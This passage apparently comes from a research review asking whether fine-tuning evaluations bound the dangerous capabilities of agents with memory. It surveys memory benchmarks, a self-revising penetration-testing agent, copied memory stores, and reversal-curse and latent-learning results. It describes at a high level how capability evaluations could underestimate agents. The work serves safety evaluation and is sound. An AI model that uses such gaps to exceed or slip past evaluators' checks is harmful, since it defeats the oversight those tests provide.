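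$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{sf}} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{sl}}}.$$

If an agent scores 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it, on a task with a maximum score of 1, its normalised gain is $0.15/0.60$, or 25%. This means it gained a quarter of the points it had been missing.

They tested four memory methods. Full history keeps the entire conversation as long as it fits in the context window, and the notepad is text that the model edits itself. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE keeps a playbook and updates it after each problem. The table gives the normalised gain for the three models they ran with more than one of these methods.

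| Store | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% | not tested |
| ACE playbook | not tested | 8.6% | not tested |

Keeping the full history gave the best result overall, as Asawa and colleagues conclude, but it did not beat purpose-built memory in every comparison. Mem0 tied with full history on GPT-5.4 at the same cost, and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad, although the margins of error overlap. The clearest disappointment was ACE, which cost more than three times as much to run as full history and gained less than half as much.

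Full history also benefits here from short sequences, which run to tens of problems, and 90 at most for the radio task. After three months at a company, an agent could not reread everything it had done and would have to depend on something like the notepad or Mem0.

Asawa and colleagues designed this benchmark so that the gains come almost entirely from knowledge of one environment. They include a task only if general training could not supply its hidden structure, since otherwise a stronger model would look like a better learner. Knowledge of the review database does not help the agent with another database. They also looked separately at the first problem after each change in the environment, before the agent had any feedback on the new version. The gain on those problems almost vanished for GPT-5.4 with full history and for ACE, so what those two systems had learned was tied to the version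 they had practised on.

For the fine-tuning bound, the column names are like the password in the memory file: evaluators could simply give them to the fine-tuned copy.

### Learning a bank's rules

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) report larger gains on work that resembles an ordinary office job. They tested Spark, a memory system that is a product of their employer, The Memory Company. Their agent runs on Mistral Large, an open-weight model, and handles customer service for a simulated bank. It talks to a customer played by another model, searches about 700 policy documents for the rules that apply, and makes changes in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

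Each agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, starting a new conversation each time. Both agents could search the policy documents, so all the written rules were available to them from the start. The baseline agent still succeeded in only 6.4% of its attempts.

Tablan and colleagues gave the memory agent two levels of feedback. In the first version, it learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. In the second, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure and a comparison with its own. It then wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for in later conversations.

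| Feedback after each attempt | Success rate | Multiple of baseline | Solved of the 84 tasks the baseline never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps no memory | 6.4% | 1 | 0 |
| Right or wrong | 10.3% | 1.6 | 5 |
| Right or wrong, plus the solution after a failure | 17.0% | 2.6 | 22 |

The headline figures, 2.6 times the baseline and 22 new tasks, come from the version that received the solutions. This is a fair test of learning on the job, since people also learn from corrections and many real deployments provide them, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can discover things for itself. The difference matters for dangerous tasks, because someone who could give the agent a verified solution would already have most of what they wanted from it. The version that received only right-or-wrong feedback is closer to the case where the user has no solution to provide, and it solved five new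 tasks.

The agent's first attempts suggest that its lessons were specific to individual tasks. The agent tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round the store held lessons from most of the other tasks. If those lessons had been general, the agent with memory should have outperformed the baseline during that round. Instead, the three versions solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, which is no more than chance variation, and their results diverged only when they repeated the tasks. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own decisive rule.

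They reject the idea that the store merely caches answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. That seems fair, but recognising a familiar situation takes much less ability than handling an unfamiliar one. The agent learned how this bank treats particular requests.

The effect also appeared in a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections, and it solved 28 of the 57 tasks it had never solved without memory.

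### Skills that carry over to new questions

Improvement on tasks the agent has not seen before would be better evidence of a general skill. *Memento-Skills* measured this on two collections of questions, with Gemini-3.1-Flash as the language model. The agent practised on part of each collection and was then tested on the rest. The comparison agent retrieved skills and received feedback in the same way, but never rewrote a skill or developed new ones from its failures.

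| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of question | Varied assistant tasks with web browsing and other tools | Expert questions in eight academic subjects |
| Practice and test questions | 100 and 65 | 788 and 342 |
| Size of skill library after practice | 41 | 235 |
| Test score without skill rewriting | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test score with skill rewriting | 66.0% | 38.7% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a skill the agent refined on one biology question was often useful for other biology questions. On GAIA, a case study found that the agent never used most of its refined skills during the test, because no question was similar enough for them to apply. The GAIA gain of 13.7 points, or about nine questions, must therefore come from a minority of the skills or from another part of the system.

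The gains look smaller when the agent's test scores are compared with its scores from the first round of practice, before it retried any questions. On GAIA, it scored 65.1% in that first round and 66.0% on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 30.8% and 38.7%. These results are hard to reconcile with the comparison in the table. The test questions may have been harder than the practice questions, and the first-round scores include some learning because the agent was already writing skills. But the true benefit of a finished library could be well below the 20.8 points in the table.

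Even so, the exam result is the strongest evidence here that stored experience can provide more than local knowledge, because the test questions were new and did not share a database or a set of house rules. The skills may have contained both facts about biology and better ways of approaching biology questions. Only the latter would count as a capability under Pacchiardi and colleagues' distinction, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

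The feedback was also better than an agent would get on an unsolved problem, because the judge had the correct answers.

### A domain where the capability is dangerous

A program can usually check whether an attack on a computer system has worked, so an agent can get reliable feedback without anyone knowing the solution. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used this feedback in *CyberEvolver* to build an agent that revises itself after failed attempts on a target. They tested it with four open models in controlled environments, on security puzzles, penetration-testing exercises and known software vulnerabilities.

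The experiment started from a simple "seed" agent. Letting it try each target 16 times instead of 4 raised its average success rate by only 1.4 percentage points. The self-revising agent, limited to 16 attempts, beat the seed agent's 16-try score by an average of 13.6 points and used 17.5% fewer tokens.

After a failure, one model call summarises the attempt and another diagnoses what went wrong. The system produces several revised versions of the agent, tests them, and builds the next generation from those that got furthest. A revision can change the standing instructions, the rules for using the command line, how the agent filters the output it sees, or its library of skills. Only the skill library is a memory store in the usual sense, and changing the other parts is closer to redesigning the agent.

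One can estimate how much memory contributes alone by comparing the system with ACE, which keeps a text playbook and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. Fan and colleagues ran ACE with a separate playbook for each target and the same limit of 16 attempts, and also with one playbook shared by all targets. The averages below weight each combination of model and test in their results equally.

| Agent | Attempts | Average success rate |
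|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 4 | 28.0% |
| Seed agent | 16 | 29.5% |
| ACE, one playbook for all targets | 4 | 26.1% |
| ACE, one playbook per target | 16 | 33.3% |
| Self-revising agent | 16 | 43.0% |

The playbook for each target adds about 3.8 points over the seed agent's 16 tries, a little more than a quarter of the full gain. The other ten points cannot be attributed entirely to redesign, because the skill library is also a memory store. The system edited it in 89% of its revisions, far more often than it changed the agent's general strategy. Most of those edits added skills, and the system almost never deleted one. ACE also runs on its own agent, so part of the difference may be unrelated to memory.

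Fan and colleagues tested their system with other parts removed, but not with only the skill library switched off. In the setting they used for these tests, the full system solved 37.5% of targets. This fell to 32.5% when a plain summary replaced the structured diagnosis, to 30.0% when the system followed a single line of revisions instead of several competing ones, and to 27.5% when the model rewrote everything at once without dividing the agent into parts. A good deal of the gain therefore depends on how the system searches for revisions, although it records most of what it finds as skills. At most, one can say that text notes alone explain about 4 points, and that notes and skills together explain a larger share that nobody has measured.

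The shared playbook did slightly worse than the seed agent given the same number of attempts. Lessons from one target apparently did not help on the next, and may have hurt performance. Fan and colleagues did not study whether their own system's skills carry over between targets. They argue that security targets differ so much that an agent should adapt to each one separately. By that account, the agent mainly gains knowledge of the target it is working on.

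That is less reassuring here than it would be for customer service, because an attacker may need to get into only one system, and knowledge of that system is then what the attacker lacks. The result also bears on OpenAI's estimate for repeated attempts by gpt-oss, which assumed no memory between attempts. The seed agent soon stopped gaining from repeated attempts, but success kept rising when each new attempt could draw on a diagnosis of the last one.

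These results show that running a fixed agent many times independently gives a poor estimate of what the same weights can do. Fan and colleagues did not fine-tune the models they tested, so their results don't show whether a fine-tuned model would have scored lower than the self-revising agent.

### Copying a store to another agent

Training stores what an agent learns in its own weights, which a different model cannot use. Notes are ordinary text, so almost any model can read them.

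Tablan and colleagues tested this by swapping the stores that their two models had built with corrections, and freezing them so that neither model could add to the store it received. Mistral Large went from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read Sonnet's notes. That is well above the 17.0% it reached with its own store, and slightly above the 24.8% that Sonnet, a much stronger model, scored without notes. Sonnet also improved, to 31.4%, when it read Mistral's notes, because the two models had solved different tasks.

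Both stores drew on the verified solutions to these same tasks, so part of what Mistral received was Sonnet's answers to them. However, MemCollab, an earlier study that Tablan and colleagues cite, found that a model can do worse with another model's memory than with none, because the notes also contain habits that suited only the model that wrote them.

A weak model would probably discover few dangerous methods by itself, however long it ran, but it could learn more by loading a memory store copied from a stronger model. For the fine-tuning bound to hold, the evaluators' training data would therefore have to be as informative as the experience of every agent whose notes the deployed agent might read. The gain from copying is also immediate, as Mistral was above its own baseline from the first attempt, with no gradual improvement beforehand for anyone to notice.

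Nie and colleagues report an even larger gain with Synergy. They gave a fresh agent a bundle of experience from earlier runs of the OneMillion Benchmark, which covers professional work in areas such as law, healthcare and finance. Its mean score rose from 20.64 to 48.44, and its pass rate from 3.79% to 23.51%. The share of tasks with negative scores fell from about one in five to fewer than one in 25.

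Scores rose by 22 to 33 points in all five of the benchmark's areas. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the records contain general strategies for breaking down a problem, using tools and recovering from errors. But the experience came from runs of the same benchmark, so each area could also have improved because the bundle held records of the same or very similar tasks. Their results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, have the same weakness. One model's score rose from 63.0% to 82.6% over 15 passes, but every pass used the same 500 repairs, so from the second pass on, the agent could look up what it had done before. They have not yet tested whether experience from one benchmark helps on another, which would help distinguish general strategies from remembered tasks.

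## Why models generalize differently from context and from fine-tuning

The fine-tuning bound depends on how training a model on some experience compares with letting the model read it. Memory experiments usually compare an agent that has notes with the same agent without them, so they don't test this. The extraction condition requires training to raise the score at least as much as reading does. Since 2023, researchers have known of a simple kind of fact for which training raises the score less than reading.

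### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They worded each fact in 30 ways but kept the order fixed, so that the name always came before the description or always after it. Then they asked the models about the facts in both directions.

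When the name came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the description from the name 50% of the time and the name from the description 0% of the time. Given the description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. When the description came first, it scored 96.7% in the trained direction and 0.1% in reverse. Neither a larger dataset nor extra facts written in both orders helped.

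When the statement was in the prompt, the same models could reverse the relation. GPT-3 models of four sizes did so 97% to 100% of the time. This test was easy, though, because each prompt contained the one relevant statement and three worked examples.

The failure probably affects what models learn in their original training too. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, it succeeded 79% of the time. Given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is more tentative because the researchers did not know which sentences GPT-4 had trained on.

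The likely cause is that these models are trained to predict each token from the ones before it. When a training sentence gives Tom Cruise's name and then his mother's, the model is trained to produce her name after his, but not his after hers. If the sentence is in the context, both names are available, and the model can go from either one to the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. Training only on the forward direction leaves zeros in the part of the weights needed for the reverse answer, so the right answer scores no higher than any wrong one.

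In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to fix the failure by changing the training. They first reproduced it in Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, which correctly answered close to 0% of reversed questions about the celebrities after ordinary training. They then put a copy with some words hidden before each training sentence, so that the model had to work out the hidden words from the rest. This raised the score to 45%, but it fell back to 0% if they never hid the name that answers the reversed question.

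The repair seems to work by teaching the reverse as a second fact. When Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the model's internal activity, a simple classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. Models that read text in both directions can avoid the problem altogether. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a diffusion language model, which reads text this way, avoided it at every scale of training data.

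### The same documents, trained on or read

A fair comparison between context and fine-tuning must give both methods the same material, and that material must be new to the model. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ensured the material was new by making up words. One of their datasets has 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which the model must reverse. Another has 69 syllogisms. For example, the model reads that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and must conclude that all troff are yomp.

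The largest dataset copies the structure of real knowledge about animals and objects but replaces the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense, so that dogs become "gruds". It covers 110 categories in 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles. Some test questions rephrase a fact from the articles, while others reverse a fact or combine two. The hardest questions concern categories for which the articles state only the larger category each belongs to, so the model must infer everything else from that.

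Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, for 200 to 1,000 steps on batches of 8 or 16 examples, with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. For the context condition, they pasted the whole training set into the prompt, except with the largest datasets. For those, they pasted a random eighth of the documents, because the documents overlapped and very long prompts made the model less accurate. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right completion a higher probability than the wrong ones.

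They also tested a third method, augmented fine-tuning. Before training, a model reads the documents in its context and writes out what follows from them, and the researchers add these inferences to the training data.

| Test | Fine-tuning alone | Documents in context | Augmented fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed facts about invented celebrities | Near zero | Near the maximum | About as good as context |
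| Reversed nonsense comparisons | Worse than context | Somewhat better | Better still |
| Nonsense syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Better still overall |
| Reversals and syllogisms in the large dataset | Above chance on reversals | Clearly better | Often better than context |
| Categories with a single known fact | Poor | Hardly better | Still poor |

Providing facts in context had the clearest advantage over fine-tuning on the celebrity facts. The fine-tuned model did worse on these than a model that had never seen them, because it always favoured the names it had been trained to produce, whatever the question. A score near zero therefore reflects a bias from training as well as a failure to make the inference.

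The gain was smaller on the nonsense comparisons, perhaps because models process nonsense poorly. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with invented words, the score from context fell substantially. The advantage of context might therefore be larger with real documents than in most of these tests.

Fine-tuning did generalize to some reversals in the large dataset. One suggested explanation is that related facts linked the two terms indirectly. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which would give it another link from eagles back to birds. A model is thus less likely to be limited to using a fact in one direction if it learned that fact alongside many related ones than if it learned an isolated fact about one celebrity.

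The advantage of context also depends on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, context did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms. The main experiments used only one family of models, so the 2026 replications are important.

All these tests concern facts, whereas a capability is closer to knowing a procedure. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary experiment with an invented operation on formulas, the "derivatoid", which resembles taking a derivative but follows different rules. For example, $b^x$ becomes $x^b$, and "sin" becomes "meep". They gave the model worked examples with some combinations of functions and tested it on combinations it had not seen.

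With only a few examples, learning from context worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more examples hardly changed the in-context score, but the fine-tuned model kept improving. This pattern favours the evaluators, who usually have far more examples of the dangerous task than the agent does.

### Learning something before it is useful

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that reversal is one case of a much broader failure, not just a quirk of grammar. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments on rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but they learned where both were before they had any use for the information. When the same rats were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place.

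To describe this formally, let $x$ be a document or an episode, $t$ a task that concerns it, and $f(x,t)$ the correct output. The model trains on sequences of the form

$$[\,x,\; t,\; f(x,t)\,].$$

Let $t'$ be another task that applies to $x$. The model has learned to do $t'$ from other documents but has never practised it on $x$. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on $x$ with $t$ will not, in general, let the model do $t'$ on $x$ once $x$ is no longer in the context.

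In their example, $x$ is "Plato taught Aristotle", $t$ is "Who did Plato teach?" and $t'$ is "Who taught Aristotle?" They predict the following results:

| | "Who did Plato teach?" | "Who taught Aristotle?" |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence is in the context | Correct | Correct |
| The sentence is only in the training data | Correct | Wrong |

The three correct answers rule out simpler explanations for the wrong one. The model has stored the sentence, since it can answer the first question from its weights. It can also reverse the relation when the sentence is in its context. But it cannot reverse the relation when it has to recall the sentence from its weights.

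Lampinen and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch. In one test, the models learned 4,096 codebooks, each mapping 40 input symbols to output symbols. The training data included the full definition of every codebook, but for some codebooks it never used certain symbols in a coded message. The trained models could recite the definitions and encode messages when a definition was in the context. But they scored close to zero when they had to encode the unused symbols from memory. They failed in the same way on reversals.

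In the maze tests, the agents moved around grids of rooms containing 20 objects and could see only a five-by-five patch of squares. During training, their goals were 15 of the objects in each maze, and they often passed the other five on the way. Some agents learned by reinforcement from images, and others imitated ideal routes written as text characters. Both groups were much worse at reaching the five objects that had never been goals.

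An agent at work is in a similar situation. While repairing a company's backup system, it may see which accounts exist, which servers trust each other and which updates have failed. Even if these details don't matter for the repair, they could be very useful to somebody who later asks the same agent to break in.

Lampinen and colleagues then added what they call oracle retrieval, which places at least one relevant past episode in the model's context, in most tests alongside irrelevant ones. With this addition, the models largely solved the codebook and reversal tests. In the mazes, the agents improved significantly but still did far worse than on objects they had practised reaching. Irrelevant episodes alone did not help, so the gain did not come from longer inputs.

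An oracle is more reliable than an agent's own memory because it always finds the right episode. In the text mazes, the researchers had to choose episodes that started at or near the agent's current position. In practice, an agent has to search for itself, and the results of *Memento-Skills* depended heavily on the search method. The models also needed training to use their context. Without training documents that showed a fact and its reverse together, the reversal score reached only about 12% even with the oracle.

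Oracle retrieval also returns the episode itself. If the agent's only note on the backup repair is "restart the service after each update", no search will recover the accounts and servers. The advantage described in *Latent learning* therefore applies mainly to agents that keep detailed records, and less to those that keep only a short file of lessons.

### Tests in which fine-tuning does as well or better

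Other experiments have found no general advantage for context. Before 2023, several comparisons had suggested that models generalize better from context, but they often compared a very large model that read examples in context with a much smaller one fine-tuned on them. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the same models in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, using seven versions of OPT with 125 million to 30 billion parameters (weights). The main tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. Each method used 16 examples.

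They then tested the models on harder sentences, designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as counting shared words. On one version of this test, fine-tuning beat learning from examples in context by 12 percentage points at 6.7 billion parameters and by 11 at 13 billion, and trailed by 2 at 30 billion. The two methods generalized similarly overall, and fine-tuning was often better. But the lead disappeared in the largest model, which was the best at using examples in its context. All of these models are small by current standards.

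Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that natural language makes such comparisons unreliable, because models may have seen the test material and nobody can measure how far a new task is from the old one. They instead use artificial languages, each a set of strings, such as sequences of digits, that a fixed grammar can generate. They count a model as having learned a language if it gives valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error.

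Researchers tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model could tell a grammar's valid strings from invalid ones almost perfectly. Given the same number of examples, most models learned better from fine-tuning than from context. The researchers then changed between one and five of the grammar's rules to test whether the learning carried over. The two methods did about equally well, and both worked only on the language closest to the original.

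Learning from context was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols. It did worst with tokens the model had rarely seen in its original training, even though the grammar was the same. This fits the drop that Lampinen and colleagues found when they gave the celebrities nonsense names.

These results do not contradict the reversal failure. Mosbach and Ghosh tested whether a model that has learned a task can apply it to new material. In the notation above, $t$ stays the same and $x$ changes. Lampinen and colleagues say in the latent-learning paper that they expect training to do well at this. Their claim instead concerns one particular $x$ that the model must later use for a different task.

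Both kinds of generalization matter for a dangerous skill. An evaluator who trains a model on hundreds of practice break-ins and tests it on new ones is working in the setting that Mosbach and Ghosh studied, where fine-tuning performs well. The reversal and maze experiments are relevant when success depends on a specific detail that the agent encountered once, while doing another job.

Two other papers from 2026 complicate this division. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* compares having a base model read a history in context with updating the same model's weights on it. Reading was better for recalling facts, as expected, but updating the weights was not consistently better for learning new tasks.

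*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports latent learning in Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the models explored mathematics problems and graphical interface tasks without reward. Unrewarded practice may well improve a model's general skill on such tasks even if the model fails to reuse a single fact for a new purpose. Still, the result makes "AI systems do not learn latently" too broad a summary.

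### Putting the missing inferences into the training data

The strongest reply to the reversal failure is that evaluators can augment the fine-tuning data. In the controlled study by Lampinen and colleagues, models fine-tuned on augmented data generalized as well as models given the information in context, and often better. To augment the data, a model first writes rephrasings and reversals of each sentence separately. It then reads the entire training set and, focusing on one document, writes as many consequences as it can find by connecting that document to the others. Fine-tuning uses the original documents and the generated text together.

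If this worked in general, the extraction condition would be safe, because a model could write down in advance whatever it can infer while reading, and then learn it.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found similar gains in *New News*. They wrote 75 invented news items with 375 questions about their consequences. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more usually answered well with the news in their context and poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. The researchers then had each model write its own questions about the news and answer them with the news in context, and fine-tuned the model on the results. In mathematics and coding, the larger models then answered almost as well as they had with the news in context.

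Training a model on enough generated text can work better than having it look things up. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) trains a model on documents and question-answer pairs generated from a set of source texts. On a reading comprehension test, the model did 4.4% better, in relative terms, than a system that retrieves passages and puts them in the context. Adding retrieval to the trained model gave a 9.1% improvement over retrieval alone, so the source texts were still useful after training.

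Developers can also skip the written inferences and train the model to behave as if the text were still in its context. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question with a worked example, the student sees only the question, and training moves the student's answers towards the teacher's. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model solved 42% of the requests without help and all of them as a teacher, although the worked example it saw was for the same request. Students trained this way learned new tasks better than models given ordinary fine-tuning, and forgot less of what they could already do.

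*Latent learning* counters that augmentation requires someone to guess which later tasks the inferences should serve. A document of ordinary length has an enormous number of implications, and nobody writing inferences from a log of backup repairs would think to cover every use someone might find for it. An agent that keeps the log can draw the inferences it needs when a question arrives.

This objection is weaker when the later questions are predictable. *SPA* (2026) expands a small set of documents into a large training set without access to those questions. This is possible for reading comprehension because most readers would ask roughly the same things about a story. It is less clear that the training set would cover an unusual use of a maintenance log.

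Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested how far the benefit of augmentation carries over to facts that were not augmented. Two of them had worked on the earlier controlled study, and the team repeated parts of it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model. They taught the model two bodies of invented facts, each in 7,140 documents, and added written inferences for the first body only. They also gave the fine-tuned and augmented models reinforcement learning on questions about the first body, which improved both models.

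On the second body of facts, the augmented model did no better than one with plain fine-tuning. It had learned the inferences it was given but had not become better at drawing inferences from other facts in its weights. Chaudhry and colleagues also think augmentation had looked good on some reversals because the generated text contained the test questions almost word for word.

They had more success training a model to reason at length before answering. They gave it a few examples of useful reasoning from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning on 974 questions to reward correct answers. The model wrote out relevant facts from its weights and combined them. It did about as well on the second body of facts as on the first, and on syllogisms it nearly matched a model with all the documents in context.

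Pure reversals remained difficult. For the invented celebrities, the reasoning model could still recall a description from a name, so it recalled one name after another and checked each person against the description in the question. This worked some of the time, while plain fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts. Putting the information in context still worked best by a clear margin. The search also depends on having few candidates. The dataset contained only 120 names, and a model could not check every person or server it had read about.

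So the failure persists in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, though in a narrower form. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable, reason for longer, and may be better at retrieving knowledge stored in their weights.

### An evaluator who knows the task but not the experience

In these experiments, Lampinen and colleagues had the documents and had to guess the later questions. An evaluator who worries about break-ins is in almost the reverse position, because they know the later question but the documents do not exist yet.

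Suppose an agent spends a month repairing a company's backups. Its logs show, among thousands of other details, that the backup service uses the same account as the payroll server. Evaluators with these logs could tell a model to list everything in them that would help an intruder, then train on that list, which would probably include the shared account. They would not need to guess what to infer from the logs. The rejoinder is therefore much weaker when evaluators know the dangerous task, and for such a task training might well extract as much from the logs as reading does.

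But the evaluators do not have the logs, and augmentation cannot produce facts about a company they have never seen. They can only train the copy on practice networks, some of which have shared accounts. That should teach it to look for shared accounts on any network, which is the more general ability and arguably the one they set out to measure. In terms of the earlier inequality, augmentation can help secure $S(\theta^{*}_{E}, \varnothing) \geq S(\theta, m_{E})$, where the experience is available. It helps much less with $S(\theta^{*}_{D}, \varnothing) \geq S(\theta^{*}_{E}, \varnothing)$, where the evaluators' data has to substitute for that experience.

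Evaluators could reply, as with the password, that a shared account is only a fact and that they would give the copy that fact too. But if they fine-tune the copy on the logs, it may learn to repair backups and still fail to use the account for a break-in. If they put the logs in its context instead, it can use whatever the logs contain. A fair comparison would therefore have to supply the facts as text in the copy's context.

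The same applies to what the model learned before the evaluation. Its original training data may contain two facts that are dangerous only in combination, or one that is useful only in reverse. A test without documents could miss the danger, and an agent that happens to save the right page could then exceed the test score. Wallace and colleagues partly avoided this in the biology part of the gpt-oss evaluation by letting the model search the web while it worked. Training the copy to reason over its own knowledge, as Chaudhry and colleagues did, would also help, since their model also reasoned this way about facts for which nobody had prepared inferences.

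It is less clear what happens when the agent's experience teaches it a new method. The derivatoid experiment is the closest evidence, and augmentation did less well on it than on facts. The added text was a remark, placed before each answer, about the types of function involved. It improved the score with eight training examples but made less difference with four. It did not help when it came after the answer, or when a language model wrote it from an untuned prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the remark mostly helped the model to think during the test. So there is little evidence that a model can turn a few experiences of a procedure into a skill in its weights by writing about them.

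Fine-tuning may also make a model worse at using notes. As the models in Park and colleagues' experiments became better at answering from their weights, they often became worse at answering with the same news in their context. Longer training often restored the ability, and the cause is unknown. Evaluators might try to account for memory by giving notes to the fine-tuned copy, assuming it can do everything the original can. If training has damaged the copy's use of context, $S(\theta^{*}, m)$ could be lower than $S(\theta, m)$, so evaluators would also need to test the original model with the notes.

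## Context and weight updates compared on the same experience

Tests with invented facts leave out most of what an agent does at work. To check the extraction condition on real jobs, researchers have to give one model the same tasks and let it learn from them once through context and once through weight updates. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues did this in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with about 9 billion weights.

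### The same tasks, read or trained on

The agent worked on 109 tasks in four environments. It repaired 22 reported bugs in xarray, a Python library for handling data. It wrote code to operate a set of simulated apps, mostly to organise files (21 tasks). It measured temperatures and melting points in a text-based laboratory (22 tasks), and it corrected faulty SQL queries to a financial database (44 tasks). The tasks in each environment share features that an agent can learn, such as how the code is laid out or what the apps' commands are called.

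The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each task, so no attempt could draw on another, and its score was the share that succeeded. After scoring, the agent could learn from those attempts and from further attempts at the same task, which did not count towards the score. Each score therefore measures what the agent carried over from earlier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran every method on five task orders and compared it with a stateless baseline.

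To test learning from context, the researchers put transcripts of past attempts into the prompt, along with the grader's verdicts. They used no summaries or retrieval, partly because raw history had done well in *Continual Learning Bench*. The transcripts had to fit within about 76,000 tokens, so the researchers tried keeping either the best attempt from every round, even a failed one, or at most one success per task. Once the space was full, the agent either dropped its oldest transcripts or stopped adding new ones. On average, the best policy was to keep only successes and stop adding transcripts when the space ran out.

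### How GRPO and SDPO change the weights

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, training uses the difference between that reward and the average of all 16:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j.$$

Training makes the model's choices in an attempt more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. For example, if four of 16 attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the other twelve fail with a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.25, so $A_i$ is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all 16 fail, every $A_i$ is zero and GRPO gets no training signal from that round.

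SDPO can train a model even when every attempt fails. It uses a copy of the model as a teacher and gives the copy a hint, which is a successful attempt at the same task or, if there is none, the feedback on the failed one. Training then moves the model's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model learns to act as if it had seen the hint. The self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues works similarly. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the teacher's in-context learning to make good use of the hint.

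Both methods trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model while the original weights stay fixed. GRPO made eight updates per task and SDPO made three.

### Context gained more, except on SQL

The table gives average success rates. The context columns use the policy that did best overall.

| Environment | No adaptation | SDPO | GRPO | Context | Context and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
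| Code repair | 13.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Apps | 57.7% | 44.8% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 19.2% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| SQL | 28.5% | 27.8% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Mean | 28.8% | 27.1% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Context raised the mean by 20.6 points and GRPO raised it by 8.2. Context still ranks first with its worst policy, which averaged 43.5%. GRPO improved results reliably, beating the baseline in 19 of the 20 combinations of environment and task order.

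On the SQL tasks, GRPO was slightly ahead of context, though by much less than the margin of error. This environment had about twice as many tasks as the others, which may have helped GRPO. A transcript in context can help on the very next task, while training builds up over many small updates, so an average over the whole sequence favours context. That average doesn't measure a capability ceiling, which is the best the agent will ever do. GRPO might have caught up in the other environments if their sequences had been longer.

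Tight limits on each attempt probably helped context too. For code repair, Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed 40 turns instead of the default 250, and the agent without memory often ran out of turns. With transcripts, it finished far more attempts. Some of context's lead might disappear if every version had looser limits.

Even so, learning from context needed very little material. In the code-repair runs that kept both failures and successes until the context was full, transcripts from only about three tasks fit, yet the success rate rose to 35.6%.

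### Fewer look-ups and fewer checks

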